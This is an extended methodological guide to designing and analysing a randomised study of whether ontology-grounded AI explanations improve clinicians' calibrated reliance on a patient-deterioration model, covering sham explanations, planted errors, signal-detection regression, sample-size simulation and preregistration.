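A weak raw-code display is another common mistake. If clinicians see bare code numbers, the ontology explanations will do better simply because they are readable. The raw-code group should see each code's name in words and get as many lines as the ontology group. Even then, the result depends on the number of lines, since a list of ten codes would have shown the three sepsis diagnoses. If the raw-code group makes the same decisions as the prediction-only group and spends no longer on each case, its members probably ignored the display.

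If a study can fund only three groups, which ones to include depends on its purpose. A developer deciding whether to map a model's inputs onto SNOMED CT needs the raw-code group. Researchers who want to know whether clinicians verify the explanation or are merely persuaded by it need the sham group.

### Building the sham

The sham should look like a real explanation and carry no information about the prediction. One way to build it is to borrow concepts from another patient's explanation:

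1. Generate real explanations for the 40 study patients and for a few hundred others, who serve as donors.
2. For each study patient, pick a random donor with the same prediction (high or low risk) whose listed concepts also appear in the study patient's chart.
3. Replace the real concepts with the donor's, but keep the real numbers, so that the length and the total match.
4. Calculate how much the borrowed concepts contributed to the study patient's own estimate, and draw another donor if the share exceeds, say, a tenth. Asthma, opioids and respiratory rate might account for 2 of the woman's 38 points.
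5. Ask clinicians outside the study to rate the plausibility of real and sham explanations without knowing which is which.

The second step matters because an unrestricted swap might attribute the woman's risk to cirrhosis, which she doesn't have. Clinicians would notice and distrust the alert, so the researchers would be testing a bad explanation instead of an empty one. A study by He and colleagues deliberately tested bad explanations by shuffling features and contributions, and experts made sure that none of the shuffled explanations fitted even a rare clinical scenario. In 10 cases, the benefit of the explanations shrank or reversed. This shows that nonsensical explanations can do harm, but it doesn't show how much of the original benefit came from the content of the real ones.

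Sham explanations should also be equally plausible for right and wrong predictions. Patients whom the model gets wrong are often unusual, so borrowed concepts may fit them less well and reveal the errors. If clinicians in the sham group distinguish right advice from wrong better than those in the prediction-only group, the shams are probably helping them spot wrong predictions. If they accept less advice, whether right or wrong, the shams probably look absurd.

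Satisfaction ratings are a poor way to check whether a sham explanation has worked, because participants in the chess study *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* found placebo and real explanations about equally satisfying.

*AI enhances our performance* (2023) suggests that telling participants to be sceptical would not remove the need for a sham. Participants who expected a fake AI system to perform poorly still did better and responded faster when they believed they had its help. This also makes it less likely that an honest warning in the consent form would spoil the sham.

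Sham explanations deceive participants, so participants need a warning. The consent form can say that some of them will see inaccurate explanations, without saying who. An ethics committee should approve the plan, and researchers should use shams only with past patients' cases, never in live care. After the last case, each clinician should learn which display they saw, get the correct answers and real explanations for the wrong predictions, and be able to withdraw their data.

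The debriefing also protects future patients. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes earlier work in which people who had help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the help ended. A clinician shouldn't leave the study believing that mild asthma adds 12 points to a patient's risk. But clinicians talk to their colleagues, so researchers may have to withhold the details until everyone on a ward has finished. If later participants accept noticeably less advice than earlier ones, they have probably heard the details from colleagues.

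### Real errors or planted ones

A study can detect overreliance only if some of the predictions are wrong. To keep the study short, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice, which it lists as a limitation.

The model's real errors are the best source of wrong predictions to show clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians each judged nine patients from a set of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, and saw a real model's predictions for six of the nine. In cases where nearly all the predictions were wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 50% of the time when they saw the prediction and 62% of the time when they worked alone.

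Planting errors lets researchers control the number and type of errors. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed six radiologists made-up AI results for 90 chest X-rays, including 8 false positives and 4 false negatives. This works when a study shows only predictions, but it causes a problem when the study tests explanations. If researchers change "low risk" to "high risk" by hand, no real explanation of the new output exists, so they have to write one, and the study then tests what they wrote.

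A better way to plant an error is to corrupt the input, such as by attaching another patient's blood results, and run the real model on it. The prediction and the explanation then both come from the model. I would use real errors where possible and corrupted inputs to fill gaps. If clinicians in every group catch the planted errors far more often than the real ones, the planted errors were too obvious.

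Cases also need to leave room for advice to change clinicians' decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), good advice to avoid certain risky treatment plans made no measurable difference, probably because unaided clinicians chose those plans only 5.2% of the time. Researchers can run a small pilot without AI to find cases that everyone or no one gets right, then drop most of them.

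### How many wrong predictions, and whether to say so

In the example, 8 of the 40 predictions are wrong (20%). A higher share of wrong predictions would yield more data on overreliance but might change how clinicians behave. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues from a formal model that people respond less to less accurate advice, so an experiment that uses such advice underestimates the effect of a better system. A steady fall in acceptance over the session in all groups suggests that clinicians found the model worse than they had expected.

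Frequent errors don't necessarily make clinicians careful, though. Half of the advice in the sepsis study was poor. When the AI suggested plans to consider, the share of clinicians choosing one of them rose from 30% to 57% with good advice and from 2% to 18% with poor advice. The two increases did not differ significantly.

A lower share of wrong advice would be more realistic for a good model. However, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling items were generally more likely to miss targets when targets were rarer, so clinicians who catch half the errors in a study where 20% of the advice is wrong may catch less than half on a ward where 5% is wrong.

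The share of patients who deteriorate matters for the same reason. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, half of the 758 examinations were from women with cancer, far more than in routine screening. Radiologists had flagged 34% of these examinations in routine screening. When other radiologists read the same set in a study, they flagged 59% without AI support and 46% with it. Much of the AI's apparent benefit was therefore a reduction in false alarms that the study had probably helped to cause.

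Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't call a decision flawed unless participants had enough information to work out the best one, including how often each outcome occurs and how the researchers will score answers. Of 39 studies that called decisions flawed, only 10 met this standard.

The wording of the accuracy statement can also affect reliance. Vicente and Matute had 175 students classify fictitious tissue samples with a biased AI. Those who read that it was wrong 20% of the time followed its errors less than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. All groups should therefore read the same sentence with both figures. They should also learn roughly what share of the patients deteriorated, but not the exact number of errors, because near the end they could work out how many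 were left.

The worst choice is to quote the model's usual accuracy for a set of cases with extra errors. A clinician who believes that 95% of the advice is right has good reason to accept nearly all of it. Accepting the wrong advice would then look like automation bias in every group, although the researchers' instructions caused it.

### Errors that the ontology could and could not expose

The 40 cases might break down as follows:

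| Prediction | Explanation | High-risk predictions | Low-risk predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All reasons look sensible | 13 | 13 |
| Right | At least one reason looks odd | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | Could expose the error | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Could not expose the error | 2 | 2 |

The woman with the old sepsis diagnoses is one of the two patients with wrong high-risk predictions whose explanations could reveal the error. Half of the 40 patients deteriorated, 16 with correct high-risk predictions and 4 with wrong low-risk predictions.

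The six right predictions with odd reasons are easy to forget, but without them a clinician could appear to have excellent judgement by rejecting every prediction with an odd explanation. In this illustrative set, 4 of the 10 predictions with odd reasons are wrong, compared with 4 of the other 30, so an odd reason is a cue to check the chart but doesn't prove an error. Researchers should estimate the real proportions from a large sample of the model's outputs, because the measured discrimination will be too high if odd reasons are a better guide to errors in the study than on the ward.

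Before anyone takes part, two clinicians outside the study should decide which errors are exposable, meaning that a competent colleague would recognise something in the explanation as wrong. They should base this on the chart, the real explanation and the outcome. If researchers classify the errors after seeing the results, they will be tempted to call an error exposable because people caught it. The cases with exposable errors and those with other errors should also be about equally hard for unaided clinicians. Otherwise, a difference between the two groups might be due to the patients rather than the explanations.

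A study needs more than one case of each kind. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022) presented 23 health professionals with ten invented patients who had cancer and COVID-19. The model assessed only the severity of COVID-19, so it wrongly recommended discharge for two patients who needed admission for other reasons, such as complications of chemotherapy. A chart of contributing features can't show an emergency that the model doesn't assess, so it couldn't have exposed either error. One error appeared with an explanation and the other without, so any difference in how often participants caught them could be due to differences between the two patients.

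### Checking the answers and the explanations

The outcome alone is not a sufficient answer key, because a patient may have stayed well by luck or because staff acted on an alert. Researchers can avoid the second problem by choosing patients from a period when the model was running but no one on the wards could yet see its alerts. A panel of physicians can then read the full record, including what happened later, and judge whether deterioration was foreseeable. Cases where the panel and the outcome agree are the safest to use. Jabbour and colleagues had several physicians review each chart. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) took its answers for 40 X-rays of dogs from 10 to 13 radiologists working independently.

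The panel must not see the model's output, because it may sway their judgements. If the model scores much better against the panel's judgements than against the actual outcomes, this may have happened.

The explanations need checking as well. Researchers can remove the codes behind each listed concept and run the model again. If deleting the three sepsis codes leaves the woman's estimate at 46%, the explanation was probably unfaithful. Comparing two explanation methods also helps. Rahman and colleagues showed clinicians a correct alert with explanations from two methods. One method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the other method's three factors didn't include it. The clinicians weren't much concerned about such discrepancies as long as the alerts were accurate, so researchers can't rely on participants to report an unfaithful explanation. With only 40 patients,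 someone trained in clinical coding can check every translation from code to concept by hand.

Experts' ratings of whether explanations are medically correct do not show whether they are faithful to the model. He and colleagues built medical rules into their explanation method, and the overlap between experts' chosen factors and the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. In the original explanation of one case, the combination of rising blood sugar and a reduced insulin dose lowered the recommended dose. After the rules were applied, the explanation showed the combination raising the dose, which makes medical sense. But the rules changed only the explanation, not the model that had recommended the dose. If the model really had lowered the dose because of that combination, the corrected explanation hid a fault that a doctor could have caught. Researchers should suspect that faults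 are being hidden in this way when the explanations of wrong predictions all look as sensible as those of right ones.

### A first answer, or advice from the start

Clinicians can judge each case before they see the advice, or see the case and the advice together. Fogliato and colleagues randomly assigned 19 veterinary radiologists to one of these procedures. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers. Both groups took about the same time overall.

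People's confidence in their own answers may be part of the reason. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants disagreed with the AI's answer in 206 trials. Their odds of adopting the AI's answer fell by 42% for each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale.

Asking for a first answer will therefore probably make clinicians look less ready to accept advice than they would be on a ward where the alert comes first. I would still ask for one, because it shows which decisions the advice changed and all four groups follow the same procedure. If the budget allows, a further group could see the ontology-grounded explanation from the start, to show how much asking for a first answer affects the results.

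Clinicians should give their first answer immediately before they see the advice, not weeks earlier as in the first melanoma study. They should very rarely change an answer that the advice agreed with, so researchers can count these changes to check for changes of mind unconnected with the model.

### One display per clinician, or several

In a between-person design, each clinician sees one display throughout. In a crossover design, each clinician sees several displays in turn and serves as their own comparison, so the study needs fewer clinicians. The drawback is that clinicians carry what they learn from one display to the next. A clinician who learns from the ontology-grounded explanation that the model does not use dates will still know this when the explanation is no longer shown. Clinicians who have seen both real and sham explanations may also work out what the study is about.

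Kayser and colleagues tried to limit this in their crossover by randomising the order of the displays, enforcing three-minute breaks and telling participants that each display came from a different AI model. Wysocki and colleagues gave everyone five patients without an explanation and then five others with one, so practice, patients and explanation all changed together. If clinicians improve steadily within each stage as well as between stages, practice probably accounts for some of the gain.

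A study can let software decide at random for each case whether to show the explanation. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that this kind of design gives biased results when people adapt to a tool. Suppose an explanation raises agreement with the model by 10 percentage points when clinicians first see it, and by 20 once they are used to seeing it every time. If they see it in only half of the cases, they adapt only about halfway, and the study finds an increase of about 15 points. A hospital that then showed the explanation in every case would get more agreement, and perhaps more overreliance, than the study suggested. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with repeated exposure.

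In one proposed design, some clinicians gain the tool and others lose it, at staggered times. This separates the tool's immediate effect from the effect of habit, and shows whether clinicians decide worse once the tool is gone. But it leaves few clinicians on each schedule. With the 40 cases in ten blocks of four, comparing just two displays would require at least 20 clinicians, one per schedule.

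For a first study, the between-person design is the safest choice. Researchers should randomise clinicians separately within each profession and level of experience, so that one group doesn't end up with most of the senior doctors. Each clinician should also see the cases in a different random order.

### Training, feedback and time

All groups, including the prediction-only group, need the same amount of training. Jabbour and colleagues introduced their display with a model that identified objects in ordinary photographs, which taught clinicians to read the display without suggesting how good the medical model was. Fogliato and colleagues required participants to correctly answer all ten questions about the task and the AI's output before starting. A few practice cases with answers, including one wrong prediction, would also give clinicians a realistic idea of the model.

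Researchers should explain the scoring to clinicians and use the same scoring for any bonus and the analysis. If the bonus rewards all correct answers equally but the analysis penalises a missed deterioration more heavily than other errors, clinicians who try to maximise their bonus will look reckless.

Feedback should stop once the main cases begin. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, told 68 nurses and physicians after every case whether the AI had been right. This suited their aim of studying how trust changes, but it also taught participants to expect errors. Everyone began with four correct recommendations followed by two wrong ones, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were wrong overall. Trust fell over the session in one series of cases but not in the other. In a study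 of explanations, a trend like this would make it hard to tell what clinicians learned from the display and what they learned from the feedback.

The same study shows how a time limit can make results hard to interpret. Participants had 45 seconds per case in one series and no limit in the other, but the cases also differed, so the results don't isolate the effect of time pressure. Choudhury and colleagues also counted 50 unrecorded answers as rejections, although a clinician who runs out of time has not rejected anything.

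A tight time limit could bias the main result of a study of explanations. Kayser and colleagues' participants took an average of 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 43 with a written one. Groups with more to read would therefore miss more answers and, if these counted as rejections, would seem less prone to overreliance. Researchers should record missing answers separately and compare them between groups. If they also want to study time pressure, they should assign it at random, independently of the cases and the display. Otherwise, a generous limit is better, with the 40 cases split over two sittings.

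### Which clinicians to recruit

Participants should be the people who would receive the alerts, which for a deterioration model means ward nurses and junior doctors. They need to know enough to recognise an error that an explanation can expose, but not so much that they never need advice. This is partly why Kayser and colleagues did not recruit specialist radiologists.

Recruiting through online panels is quick but risky. Choudhury and colleagues did this without verifying anyone's professional licence. Of the 68 participants, 59 were nurses, who had to accept or reject diagnoses and treatment recommendations that a physician would normally make. The nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations, but it is hard to know how much of this was due to overreliance and how much to giving participants the wrong task.

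The answers participants give before seeing the advice are the best check on recruitment. If these are barely better than guessing, the participants probably know too little to use any explanation. If they are nearly always right, few will disagree with correct advice, so there will be almost no errors for the advice to correct.

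## Sample size, statistical analysis and rules for reading the result

For each of the 40 patients in the hypothetical study, each clinician gives a first answer, sees the prediction with one of the four displays, and gives a final answer. The main analysis has to separate a change in discrimination from a change in the tendency to accept predictions.

### A regression for accepting advice

A probit regression can estimate both changes at once. For two groups, one with an explanation and one without, the model is

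P(accept) = Φ(b0 + b1 × E + b2 × R + b3 × E × R)

P(accept) is the probability that the clinician's final answer follows the advice. E is 1 if the clinician saw the explanation and 0 if not. R is +½ if the advice was right and −½ if it was wrong. The function Φ reverses the z used to calculate d′, so it turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, note that this regression is mathematically equivalent to a signal detection model with two equally wide distributions. Without the explanation, the distance between right and wrong advice is (b0 + ½b2) − (b0 − ½b2) = b2, which is d′. With the explanation, b1 also cancels and the distance is b2 + b3, so b3 is the change in discrimination. If b1 is positive and b3 is near zero, clinicians accepted more advice without getting better at judging it.

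The invented dataset of 200 cases gives these values:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Persuasive explanation | Calibrating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | Readiness to accept advice without the explanation (−c) | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| b1 | Change in that readiness | +0.52 | +0.04 |
| b2 | Discrimination without the explanation (d′) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| b3 | Change in discrimination | +0.02 | +1.26 |

Many analysts would code R as 0 and 1 instead. That leaves b3 unchanged, but b1 then applies only to wrong advice. For the calibrating explanation, b1 would be −0.59, which looks like a large fall in acceptance although overall readiness hardly changed.

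A positive b1 may arise because clinicians lowered their threshold for accepting advice or because the explanation made all advice seem more credible. *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning* points out that such data cannot separate the two. This matters little for this study, because either way clinicians accept more advice whether or not it is right.

Comparing raw percentages would be simpler but can give the wrong answer. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 84% to 98% and of wrong advice from 50% to 84%. The gap shrinks from 34 points to 14, so discrimination seems to have fallen, but d′ is about 1 both with and without the explanation. Trippas and colleagues describe how this problem affected decades of research on logical reasoning, in which psychologists compared percentages and concluded that people were worse at spotting invalid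 arguments with believable conclusions. When Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, they found that believability had no general effect on discrimination. Collecting more data only makes the mistaken result look more certain.

Like d′, the regression assumes that the two distributions are equally wide. Trippas and colleagues found no systematic violation of this assumption in reasoning studies, but *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* reports that recognition memory data consistently violate it. Clinicians' judgments of advice could follow either pattern, so the study should collect confidence ratings to test the assumption.

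### Variation between clinicians and between cases

The statistical model needs random effects, which are terms that let each clinician and each case differ from the average, because some clinicians accept nearly every prediction and some wrong predictions mislead nearly everyone. Multi-reader studies in radiology already do this. For example, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* treated both readers and cases as random.

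Clinicians differ in discrimination as well as in overall readiness to accept advice, so the statistical model needs a separate effect of R for each clinician (a random slope) in addition to a separate baseline (a random intercept). Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments with this design, using 24 participants and no true interaction. Without the slope, 17% of datasets showed a false interaction when participants gave 4 answers per condition, and 40% did when they gave 16. With the slope, the rate was about 6%. Barr's outcomes were continuous measurements, but the same reasoning applies to yes-or-no decisions.

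Each case also needs its own effect of E, because every group sees every case and an explanation may help with one patient but mislead with another. If the full model fails to converge, researchers should drop other terms before these two slopes.

*Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) is a tutorial on fitting these models. One advantage of the regression approach is that clinicians who accept no wrong advice can stay in the analysis without a correction, even though their d′ would be infinite if calculated separately.

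### Using only first disagreements

The main analysis can keep only the cases where the clinician's first answer differed from the advice. Selecting cases by what clinicians do can easily bias a randomised comparison, but here clinicians answer before they see the advice or explanation for that patient, so neither can influence whether the case is included.

Explanations for earlier patients can still influence a nurse's first answers. After fifteen explanations that mention heart rate and age, she may give both more weight in those answers. She will then disagree with the model less often, and the cases where she still disagrees will differ from those in the prediction-only group. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* raises a similar possibility, that a model's bias interacts with people's own biases over time.

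One remedy is to collect every first answer before showing any advice, as Guo and colleagues do in an illustrative design with 20 cases per person. With 40 patients, the delay would give clinicians time to forget a case or change their minds for unrelated reasons. Asking immediately before the advice still seems better, with three checks:

- Compare how often each group first disagreed with the model, early and late in the session.
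- Repeat the analysis with only the first ten cases that each clinician saw.
- Analyse all final decisions, whatever the first answer was. This keeps the randomised comparison intact.

If the groups' disagreement rates diverge and the three analyses give different answers, the result for first disagreements is not safe to use alone.

### A first estimate of the number of clinicians

Suppose clinicians accept 40% of wrong advice without the explanation, and researchers want to detect a fall to 25%. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size) and a two-sided 5% significance level, the usual formula gives

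n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 150 decisions per group

The formula assumes independent decisions, but those of one clinician tend to be alike. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the number by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + correlation × (decisions per clinician − 1)

If each clinician contributes 5 usable wrong-advice cases and the correlation between cases from the same clinician is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. Each group then needs 150 × 1.4 = 210 decisions, which requires 42 clinicians per group, or 168 across the four groups. By comparison, Spitzer and colleagues divided 101 radiologists among four groups and described their sample as substantially larger than those of related studies.

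Five usable cases out of 40 is realistic. Across ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, people first disagreed with right advice in 21% of cases and with wrong advice in 13%, which would be about 8 and 5 cases here. The 40% starting rate may be too high. In those datasets, people who first disagreed with wrong advice went on to accept it only 20% of the time, which leaves less room for improvement. A pilot should measure the starting rate before anyone fixes the sample size.

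The required number changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Plan | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|
| Basic plan | 42 |
| Correlation of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 54 |
| 10 usable wrong-advice cases per clinician instead of 5 | 29 |
| Fall from 20% to 10% instead of 40% to 25% | 55 |
| 80% chance of a significant fall against two comparison groups at once | 53 |
| Test of b3, with acceptance of right advice at 50% in both groups | 44 to 73 |

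The study needs more clinicians to beat two comparison groups than one because either test can fail by chance. With 42 clinicians per group, the chance of passing both is only about 69%. The test of b3 needs more clinicians because it also depends on decisions about right advice, which add noise. The lower figure applies if clinicians who readily accept wrong advice accept right advice just as readily, since that shared tendency cancels out, and the upper figure applies if the two tendencies are unrelated.

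Estimates of an interaction can be imprecise even in a large study. Mishra and colleagues recorded 3,840 decisions in their used-car experiment. The effect of explanations on accepting advice differed between right and wrong advice by about 0.14 on their logistic scale, with a standard error of 0.165. Converted to d′, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.3. This interval may be too narrow, because their registered model had no random slopes.

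### Why more clinicians may not be enough

The calculation so far ignores differences between cases. Suppose the explanation can expose the error in half of the wrong predictions, where it lowers acceptance by 30 points, and has no effect on the rest. The average fall is still 15 points, but the effect now has a standard deviation of 15 points between cases. If the 8 wrong predictions are a random sample of the model's errors, this variation alone gives the average a standard error of 15/√8 = 5.3 points. That is as large as the standard error due to the 42 clinicians per group, and recruiting more clinicians does not reduce it.

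| Clinicians per group | Wrong predictions in the study | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 8, seen by everyone | 51% |
| 84 | 8, seen by everyone | 63% |
| 42 | 24, of which each clinician sees 8 | 68% |
| 42 | 16, seen by everyone | 74% |
| Unlimited | 8, seen by everyone | 81% |

Tripling the pool of wrong predictions helps more than doubling the number of clinicians, and it gives the clinicians no extra work. Researchers would prepare 120 patient cases in the same proportions as the original 40 and draw 40 for each clinician. They would have to check three times as many explanations and outcomes. Mishra and colleagues similarly drew each participant's 16 cars from a pool of 64.

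Researchers can also include the type of error in the model as a known factor. In this example, that factor would explain all the variation in the effect and bring power back to about 80%. In practice, some variation will remain within each type of error.

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, give an example of how generalising a result requires a larger sample. With five radiologists, a comparison of two kinds of scan needed 126 patients if the conclusion was to cover only those five radiologists, 166 if it was to cover other radiologists but only those patients, and 213 if it was to cover both other radiologists and other patients. Researchers who treat the 40 cases as fixed will need fewer clinicians, but they must say that the result applies only to those 40 patients.

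Showing each clinician only one display also requires more clinicians. In the same example, a crossed design needed 8 radiologists to read both kinds of scan for 134 patients. When each radiologist read only one kind, the study needed 20 radiologists and about the same number of patients. For explanations, the extra clinicians still seem worth recruiting, because clinicians can't unlearn what they learned from an earlier display.

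### Simulating the whole study

No simple formula covers four groups, two kinds of random variation and a decision rule with several conditions. Simulation can handle all of it. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, describe the principle: generate artificial data with a known effect, analyse them as planned, and count how often the analysis finds the effect. For this study, the steps are:

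1. Create the clinicians and cases, and assign clinicians to groups.
2. Use pilot data to draw each first answer, and keep the disagreements.
3. Draw each clinician's and each case's random effects. A correlation of 0.1 between a clinician's decisions corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.43 on the probit scale. For cases, Mishra and colleagues' estimate converts to about 0.55, though it describes correct decisions about cars and is only a starting point.
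4. Calculate P(accept) for each decision and draw "accept" or "reject" with that probability.
5. Fit the planned model, apply the full decision rule, and record whether the explanation passes.
6. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The share of passes is the power, accurate to about 2.5 points either way when the true figure is 80%.

A common mistake at step 4 is to use coefficients calculated from group averages. Averaging over clinicians and cases that vary pulls percentages towards 50%, so the coefficients in the model must be larger. For example, if clinicians follow wrong advice 25% of the time instead of 40%, and follow right advice as often as before, the group averages give a b3 of 0.42. With the random effects above, the simulation needs a b3 of about 0.51 to produce the same change.

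Kumle and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest effect of interest, because published effects are often inflated, and trying a range of values for anything uncertain. They also note that setting the effects to zero shows how often the analysis gives a false positive. The most useful variant here sets b3 to zero and b1 to 0.5, which simulates a purely persuasive explanation. If that explanation passes the rule in more than a few per cent of the simulated studies, the rule or the model needs changing.

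### The decision rule

Researchers should write down before recruitment what result would count as success. A reasonable rule is that an ontology-grounded explanation improves calibrated reliance only if all of these hold:

1. Clinicians accept wrong advice less often than the prediction-only group does.
2. They accept right advice no more than a stated margin less often than the prediction-only group does.
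3. Their discrimination is better than that of the group with the attribution over raw codes.
4. Their discrimination is better than that of the group with the sham explanation.

The first two conditions concern benefit to patients, and the other two concern what causes that benefit. Doing better with the real explanation than with the sham is not enough, because clinicians might do badly with the sham and no better with the real explanation than with no explanation. Researchers don't need to correct for multiple tests, because a positive result requires all four conditions to hold. They would need to if meeting any one were enough.

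With four groups, three indicators replace E, one for each display other than prediction only, which is the reference. Each of these three displays has its own b1 and b3, and subtracting one b3 from another gives the comparisons in conditions 3 and 4. For conditions 1 and 2, researchers can convert the model's estimates back into percentages.

The second condition is a non-inferiority test, in which the whole confidence interval must lie above the margin. A result that is "not significantly lower" doesn't satisfy it, since a tiny study would nearly always achieve that. With a margin of 10 points, 8 usable right-advice cases per clinician and true acceptance of 50% in both groups, this condition alone requires 84 clinicians per group, twice the basic plan. If the explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 5 points, 37 per group are enough. Most explanations in earlier trials did raise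 it, so fewer than 84 may be enough, but the plan shouldn't depend on that.

### Setting the margin when errors differ in cost

The margin should depend on how much harm each error does. Suppose the explanation lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 15 percentage points and of right advice by 5. The 40-case set has 5 usable cases with wrong advice and 8 with right advice, so each clinician would, on average, follow wrong advice 0.75 fewer times and reject right advice 0.4 more times. The explanation does more good than harm if following wrong advice is more than 0.4/0.75 = 0.53 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

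The balance may be different on the ward. If only 5% of predictions there are wrong, the same changes would prevent about 0.19 errors per 40 patients and add 0.48. To break even, following wrong advice would have to be 2.5 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, or about 5 times as harmful with the full 10-point loss that the margin allows. Researchers should therefore set the margin using the ward's error rate, not the study's.

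For a deterioration model, harm also depends on the direction of the error. A clinician who follows a wrong low-risk prediction or rejects a correct high-risk one may miss a patient who is getting worse, whereas the opposite errors usually lead to an unnecessary review. Guo and colleagues' framework gives each combination of decision and outcome its own payoff. A study could count a missed deterioration as 10 and an unnecessary review as 1, then compare average harm per patient between groups. People will dispute the weight of 10, so the report should also give the ratio of weights at which the conclusion changes.

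### Reading the pattern of results

| Result for the ontology-grounded explanation | What it means |
|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | It improves calibrated reliance, and both the ontology and the real reasons contribute |
| Right and wrong advice both accepted more often; b3 near zero with a narrow interval | It only raises acceptance |
| Right and wrong advice both accepted less often; b3 near zero with a narrow interval | It puts clinicians off the model without improving their judgement |
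| Better discrimination than with prediction only or the sham, but the same as with raw codes (narrow interval) | Faithful reasons help, but the ontology adds nothing worthwhile |
| Better discrimination than with prediction only, but the sham does as well (narrow interval) | The content of the reasons is not what helps; any medical text may make clinicians pause |
| Better discrimination than with the sham only | The sham probably misled clinicians; there is no evidence of benefit |
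| Discrimination improves, but only because clinicians accept more right advice | It reduces underreliance and gives no added protection against the model's errors |
| Clinicians accept fewer exposable errors and more of the others | Verification and persuasion both occur; the net effect depends on the model's usual errors |
| b3 not significant, and its interval includes a worthwhile gain | Inconclusive |
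| b3 not significant, and its interval excludes any worthwhile gain | The explanation makes no useful difference to discrimination |

Researchers often confuse the last two results. To tell them apart, they need to state in advance the smallest gain that would matter. *Beyond AI advice*, for instance, treats differences in accuracy of up to 1 percentage point as practically zero. Mishra and colleagues' interval for the gain in d′, −0.1 to 0.3, is inconclusive if the smallest worthwhile gain is 0.2, but rules out a worthwhile gain if that threshold is 0.4. They interpret their own non-significant results as limits on the size of an effect, not as evidence that there is none.

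Hillis and Schartz give a similar example from radiology, where one kind of scan had an AUC 0.044 higher than another, with a 95% interval from just below 0 to 0.088. Anyone who considers a difference of 0.08 clinically important can't tell from this result whether an important difference exists. They also say that calculating power after the study adds nothing once the interval is known.

### Subgroups

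In a study of ordinary size, researchers can examine the explanation's effect in one or two subgroups of clinicians at most, and should treat the results as suggestions for later work. If half of the participants are nurses and half are doctors, the difference between the effects in the two halves has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect would therefore take four times as many clinicians, or 168 per group on the basic plan.

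To show that an effect differs between doctors and nurses, researchers have to test the difference itself, because the effect can be significant in one group and not the other without the two effects differing. They should also define subgroups by data recorded before the first explanation appeared. "Clinicians who read the explanation carefully" is a poor subgroup because the display influences who belongs to it. Unaided skill is a better choice, but researchers should measure it on practice cases, since the first answers in the main study also determine which cases enter the analysis. *Beyond AI advice* found no systematic differences in discrimination or acceptance tendency between more and less skilled people, so there is no strong reason to expect a large subgroup effect.

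### What to register

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. It protects against choosing the analysis that gives the best result, but only if the registered outcome matches the question. Mishra and colleagues registered accuracy, which rose only because participants accepted more advice. *Deceptively simple* warns of the same problem in research on lie detection. The *p*-value for explanations in the used-car experiment (0.025) came from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have given about 0.05, so the plan should state whether the test for each condition is one-sided or two-sided.

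For the 40-case study, the registration should contain:

- the regression formula, the coding of E and R, and the order in which to drop terms if the model does not converge
- the answer key and the list of exposable errors
- the four conditions, the margin, the smallest worthwhile gain in d′ and the costs of each error
- the number of clinicians, the simulation that justifies it, and when recruitment stops
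- the treatment of missing answers and the reasons for excluding anyone
- the planned subgroups, if any

Researchers must keep the answer key and the list of errors sealed until the last clinician has finished, because participants could otherwise look them up. They can also test the complete analysis code on simulated data and register it, which leaves little to decide once the real data arrive.

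## Testing the explanations in clinical use

A good result with written cases still needs a test in live care, where several differences could change how clinicians rely on the model. A nurse who judges 40 written cases in a quiet room can give every explanation her full attention. On a night shift, the same alert might reach her while she is preparing another patient's drugs, and she might never open the explanation. Wysocki and colleagues point out that a clinician at the bedside can examine the patient and notice signs of distress that a simulated case can't reproduce. The nurse's decisions on the ward also affect a real person, and over several months she sees which alerts prove correct.

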